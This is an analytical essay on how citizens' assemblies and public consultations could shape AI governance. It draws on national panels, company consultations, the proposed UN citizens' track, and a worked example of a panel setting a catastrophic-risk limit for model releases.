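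The members of Belgium's citizens' panel on AI wrote that they had done their part and that decision makers should now do theirs. When they presented their conclusions on 25 May 2024, the prime minister, Alexander De Croo, thanked them and said, "Now it is up to us to continue the work," according to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. About two weeks later, his party did badly in the national election and he announced his resignation.

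That June, EU leaders adopted their priorities for the next five years, which the organisers had hoped the panel of 60 citizens would inspire. Any resemblance between those priorities and the panel's messages would be poor evidence of influence, because politicians who already wanted more European investment in AI could have chosen the same priorities without the panel. The deepfake proposal would have been a better test, because the panel wanted something that the law did not contain.

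The Swiss assembly met two members of the national parliament, but the report doesn't mention any authority that had promised to respond to its proposals. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. Britain's People's Panel had no official convenor. At a conference some time after it met, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said she wasn't aware of any process that gave the public a meaningful say on technologies such as AI. She would presumably have known if the panel had created a lasting way for the public to influence government.

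Ireland may provide a more serious test. Its politicians have put proposals from citizens' assemblies to referendums before, and a parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly on the subject in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the government isn't obliged to hold one.

### When a company asks the public

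Companies decide whether to release most AI models, so a panel that influenced a company could matter more than one that influenced a county. Several companies consulted the public in 2023. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models. OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed chatbots.

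The companies report that some of this public input had an effect. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules, about half of which overlapped with the company's existing ones. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to Claude 3's constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules in response. These changes are small, but they are easier to trace to public input than anything that followed the Belgian panel.

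*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that such exercises leave the company in charge, because it chooses the question, the participants and the timing, and then decides which answers are feasible. It can leave out any question that would threaten its business, such as whether to build a larger model at all. The article cites interviews with people who work in AI, which suggest that companies mostly want quick input on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in defining the problem.

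Better voting methods don't solve this. Most people want to be free from harassment, for example, but a chatbot might produce abuse that targets only one small group. A company that counted votes could find that hardly anyone considered stopping it a priority. Deliberation may help, because members of the group can explain the harm to others, but only if some of them take part. If the discussion is meant to end in agreement, they may feel pressure to go along with everyone else.

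The article names three things people need to contest a company's decision: the ability to organise, some power outside the company's control, and information from independent sources. Anthropic's disability principle shows why each matters. If the company dropped it from a later constitution, the 1,000 participants, who took part as individuals, would have no association that could object. If some of them complained anyway, the company would judge the complaint. They also couldn't easily find out whether the principle had ever changed the model's behaviour, since the company holds the training data and most of the test results.

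Anthropic replaced its constitution with a new one in January 2026. It said it had asked outside experts for feedback and would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on later versions. These scholars may well improve the document, but they have no more power than the 1,000 Americans to stop the company from ignoring them.

A company could make a fairly good case for keeping control. Unlike a thousand volunteers, it is legally responsible for its product. It may have to change a rule overnight when users find a dangerous flaw. If outsiders could challenge every decision, most challenges might come from competitors and well-funded campaigners, and a group with strong views about one kind of content could delay improvements that nearly everyone else wanted. The company could add that it didn't have to consult the public, and that criticising it for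 doing so will discourage others. The article itself accepts that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree.

This is convincing for something like how formal a chatbot should be, because users who dislike one chatbot can switch to another, but much less so for the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe. The farmer who has never used the model can't escape the risk by choosing a different product, and the company's promise to listen doesn't help him if he can't object when the company breaks it. Directors could set up an independent body to hear such objections, but they could usually abolish it too. The article therefore predicts that legislators would have to create some of these powers.

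## How could public deliberation be tied to national and international decisions?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice. But a citizens' panel that disagreed with him would change nothing by itself, because he could ignore its report. Its influence would depend on who set the question, when the panel met, what the company or the regulator was required to do with the answer, and whether the panel still existed afterwards.

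### Four choices that decide how much a panel matters

Whoever sets the question for a citizens' assembly can leave out the awkward part, such as whether to release a new AI model at all. The German-speaking region of eastern Belgium avoids this by having a permanent council of 24 residents, in place since 2019, choose the topics. Its members are drawn by lottery from people who have served on earlier assemblies. Politicians can suggest a question but can't keep one off the agenda.

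Timing matters just as much. Belgium's national panel on AI met after negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act. A panel that meets after a company has finished a model faces a similar problem, because the company has spent the money and its investors expect a product. Before training starts, the company can still change its plans cheaply, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. This is another reason to ask the public early for general limits rather than a verdict on one model.

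The decision-maker's duties should be in writing before the panel meets. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. His promise had no legal force. In eastern Belgium, by contrast, the parliament must give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. Online participation needs the same kind of commitment. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam studied schemes in the Obama administration and Singapore for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They warn that a platform can attract plenty of activity without giving anyone real influence.

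A permanent body can ask a year later what happened to its advice. But it also gives lobbyists time to get to know the members, who may start to think like insiders. Eastern Belgium limits this risk by replacing its council members after 18 months.

### Who has the last word?

Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed Democracy Levels, a framework for grading how much power an authority that used to decide alone has handed to a democratic process. The table applies a simplified version to the AI regulator.

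| What the regulator does | Who has the last word on the release |
|---|---|
| Decides without a panel | The regulator |
| Asks a panel for advice and does as it likes | The regulator |
| Follows the panel's advice or publishes its reasons for refusing | The regulator, at some political cost |
| Carries out the panel's conclusion unless parliament votes it down | Parliament |
| Carries out the panel's conclusion whatever parliament thinks | The panel |
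| Also lets the panel choose its questions and change its own rules | The panel, on anything it takes up |

Most public panels on AI so far belong in the second row. Snohomish County's assembly may belong in the third, if the county council keeps its promise to respond.

The biggest practical difference is probably between the third row and the fourth. Politicians can usually block a report's recommendations by doing nothing. If the panel's conclusion takes effect automatically, a politician who dislikes it has to vote against it publicly.

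Giving a panel more power isn't always better. Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel have no good reason to defer to it. Her objection applies fully to the last two rows, but mostly not to the fourth, because there people whom voters can remove still make the final choice. A binding panel would also be worse than an advisory one if it were badly run, for example if a company picked the speakers and wrote the briefing papers.

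### A docking point in Geneva

Public deliberation is harder to tie to international decisions than to national ones, because there is no world parliament to vote on its conclusions. The most developed proposal is in Davies, Field Reid and colleagues' *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), a white paper from the University of Sheffield and three non-profit organisations. They published it on 6 July 2026, the day the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

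In a citizens' track, international bodies would support deliberation among people from many countries, while local groups would hold community assemblies on how AI affects their schools, workplaces or farms. A *docking point* would connect the two by requiring officials to reserve a place for the results in an international meeting.

Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* suggests more concretely that citizens could contribute to the agenda before a meeting, and that people who had taken part in earlier panels could join the list of speakers. Local assemblies could question officials over a live video link. Someone would then track how the public's contributions had shaped the discussion and report back to the contributors. These suggestions are sensible, but they mostly give citizens a hearing and would not require governments to act on what they hear.

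Davies's best example of public deliberation tied to a decision is national. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about AI, which teachers ran with a toolkit. Over six weeks they collected the views of more than 1,000 students, many of whom stressed their relationships with teachers, and the department changed its standards for AI in schools. Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project, so this isn't an independent assessment. Still, the department that commissioned the discussions could also change the standards, an advantage that a UN meeting lacks.

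The campaign can also draw on a collection of more than 80 exercises in public participation on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The exercises averaged about 2,500 people, so some must have been much larger than a citizens' panel. The collection shows that many organisations are willing to ask the public about AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the answers.

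### What happened at the Dialogue

CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* that more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere. The Dialogue has a modest mandate, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes as discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice.

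The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had the campaign's written submission. They also spoke at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July where, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*, participants worked on the design of a citizens' track. But CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary does not mention the proposal. It lists the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children and "multistakeholder engagement" among the main themes. The last of these is broad enough to cover either a citizens' track or another meeting with trade associations and charities. A favourable mention in the summary would not have committed any government to act, because the document records a discussion.

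Another chance will come in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York. New co-chairs are already preparing it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies to feed into that meeting, but as of July the next steps had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026). The British dialogue on synthetic biology reportedly cost more than £400,000, and at £400,000 each, 300 assemblies would cost £120 million.

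The campaign therefore can't rely on formal panels alone. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes these panels from short community conversations and from longer, more structured community assemblies, which local groups could run with shared materials. These formats are cheaper, but a group that takes whoever turns up will be as self-selected as the people who reply to a consultation, so officials shouldn't treat its conclusions as votes.

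### The climate precedent

The campaign took its model from climate policy. Connected by Data recalls in *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) that the campaign's allies launched a citizens' track in 2025 at COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil. A global assembly on climate and food, developed with the Brazilian government, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery. They spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and produced policy recommendations.

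This shows that people from very different countries can work through a technical subject together, across languages, and agree on something, and that a host government can be willing to help. Davies considers the assembly a demonstration of how deliberation can "dock into global decision making", but does not name any decision that it changed. Changing a decision may be too much to ask of a first attempt, since nearly 200 governments have to reach consensus at a climate conference and any of them can hold out. Still, the assembly is a much better precedent for organising a global assembly than for getting governments to follow one.

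### Could an assembly set the pace of AI?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. Later that month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued that the race would continue anyway because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would pull ahead. Hélène Landemore, a theorist who wants randomly chosen citizens to make laws, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

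Their reasoning starts from what game theorists call a *stag hunt*. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one runs off after a hare, the others catch nothing. Here the stag is a shared slowdown that gives everyone time to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Suppose each of two countries values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. At 60%, it can expect 2.4 from slowing down, so it races, even though both countries would be better off if both slowed down. Credible evidence that the rival was keeping its word might raise *p* to 90%, which would make slowing down worth 3.6, more than racing.

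The argument fails if a country puts a higher value, say 5, on racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down than on a shared slowdown. It would then race even if it completely trusted its rival to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information doesn't solve it. Landemore and Tang think the race is a stag hunt because a lead in dangerous technology could ruin the leader too. Many people in both governments may agree, but an official who expects the winner to dominate the world for a century probably won't. An assembly would have to change that official's mind about whether the lead is worth having, which is harder than reassuring them about a rival.

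The assembly would not give anyone orders. Landemore and Tang want to replace coercion with assurance, which requires a way to check what companies do and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inside, but those evaluators would work at the companies' invitation and judge them by risk thresholds that the companies wrote. China has little reason to be reassured by that. An assembly could help by setting thresholds that no company or government had written. Evaluators would still have to check whether companies respected those thresholds, since people chosen by lottery can't inspect a data centre, and governments would have to act if companies didn't comply.

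### What if a powerful state says no?

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, proposes a global AI "constitution" and discusses in more detail how a public process might bind states. She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and a state that broke it would damage its own reputation. States that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips and computing power.

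Landemore concedes that many governments violate the Declaration every day. The threat of exclusion is stronger, but other governments would have to carry it out, and the United States controls much of what they might want to withhold. A coalition would still have some leverage, because American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. But Taiwan might not risk its relationship with the United States to defend an assembly's conclusions.

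Local and national governments are a more promising place to start because they can turn a recommendation into law without anyone else's permission. DemNext counts more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance around the world. But a town can do very little about a model that a foreign company releases, so addressing catastrophic risk still requires a way to tie public deliberation to international decisions.

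### Who would be in the room?

No one has a list of everyone in the world from which to draw names, so the organisers of a global assembly in 2021 randomly selected points on a map, weighted by population, and asked local organisations to recruit people nearby. This method gives those organisations some influence over who takes part.

Even with a perfect list, 100 seats would be very few for a world of 8.2 billion people, because each seat would stand for 82 million of them. India would get about 17 seats and the United States four, and there would be about a 61% chance of having no Canadian. If every UN member state had one seat instead, a resident of Saint Kitts and Nevis would be about 28,000 times as likely as a resident of India to get a seat. Either method could be defended, but a government that disliked the result would have an easy excuse to reject it. A larger assembly could reduce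 the problem but would cost more.

Landemore's August plan would reach many more people by starting with chatbots, which AI companies would use to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, so there would at least be a draft if AI developed faster than expected. Next, people would discuss and revise the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world would feed into a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the text.

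This is a good answer to the objection that deliberation is too slow, and the technology exists. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But that sample included only Claude users, and Davies warns that digital consultation misses people who never go online, although AI may already affect their work or health care. The farmer abroad who has never used the model could easily be one of them.

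The plan would also make AI companies responsible for asking the public how to restrain them. DemNext raises the general worry, asking whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can ever be real oversight. Landemore recognises part of this problem, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Her remedies include using several models, so that there is a record of where they disagree, and having people correct the draft in the slower stages.

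Public authorities might struggle to supervise AI tools for public deliberation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that most lack the staff to evaluate these tools and often give up their right to audit them. He suggests showing participants how the software classified their contributions and letting them object. A nurse who saw that her warning about a hospital system had become "concerns about reliability" could then ask for her original wording to be restored.

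A process run by governments can be captured too. Landemore would choose the UN to convene the final assembly, but member states could try to keep military AI off its agenda. The Swiss foreign ministry helped to fund the early work on the citizens' track, and Switzerland will host the 2027 AI summit where the campaign hopes to be heard. This support is useful because the Swiss government can link the citizens' track to official decisions, but it also gives the campaign a reason to avoid offending that government.

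### An illustration: the 1-in-10,000 release

A country could use the following process to decide whether to allow the model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The process is an illustration that no country has adopted, and all the numbers are invented.

1. Parliament passes a law that creates a citizens' panel of 150 people every two years and guarantees its budget. A small council of former members, chosen by lottery, writes the panel's question.
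2. Engineers explain what advanced models can do and how uncertain the risk estimates are. Scholars point out value judgements in the engineers' material and present evidence about people who can't attend. Companies, unions, patients' groups and campaigners check the briefing papers and attach their objections. None of them votes.
3. The panel spends several weekends deciding how much yearly risk of catastrophe the country should accept from all advanced models together, and for what benefits. It publishes the votes and the minority's reasons.
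4. The minister responsible has 90 days to accept the limit or ask parliament to reject it in a public vote. If neither happens, the limit takes effect.
5. When a company wants to release a model, engineers who don't work for it estimate the risk. The regulator compares the estimate with the limit, decides, and publishes its reasons. The minister answers to parliament for the decision.
6. A year later some of the panel's members return to question the regulator in public. They can ask the council to call a new panel if the limit isn't working.

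Suppose the panel sets the limit at 1 in 20,000 a year, or 5 in 100,000, and the models already on the market use up 2 in 100,000. The new model would add 10 in 100,000, so the regulator rejects it. The company then offers to release it only to hospitals, and the engineers estimate that this would add 1 in 100,000. The total would be 3 in 100,000, so the regulator can approve it.

The limit covers all models together. If the panel had instead allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 for each model, a country with twenty models could face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year without breaking any rule.

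The engineers will also be unsure of their estimate. Suppose they think the hospital release probably adds 1 in 100,000 but might add 4 in 100,000. At the higher figure, the total would be 6 in 100,000, which is over the limit. How cautious to be is a question about values, so the regulator can't settle it by asking the engineers again. The panel should decide beforehand whether its limit applies to the best or the worst plausible estimate.

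Since the panel meets in advance, the regulator could handle each application in weeks. The panel also wouldn't need secret information, such as exactly how a model could help someone make a virus. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a short essay from an online forum, recommends much the same division of labour. Citizens would set the acceptable level of risk and the limits on emergency action, specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and citizens would later review whether officials had acted legitimately. Secrecy causes most trouble in the review, because members can't judge a decision without seeing the reasons for it. A parliamentary committee with access to classified material could at least check whether the regulator's published reasons were accurate.

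An AI company could still successfully lobby parliament to reject the panel's limit. The process can't prevent this, but members of parliament would have to vote under their own names for a higher risk than the panel had accepted, and explain that choice to voters.

The farmer abroad would have no part in any of this. His own country could hold a panel on the same question and present the panel's limit at the UN Dialogue, if the Dialogue had a docking point for it. If that panel chose 1 in a million, the regulator's government would have to either explain why it was exposing him to fifty times the risk his country's panel thought acceptable, or decline to explain. If it declined, he could not vote against that government.
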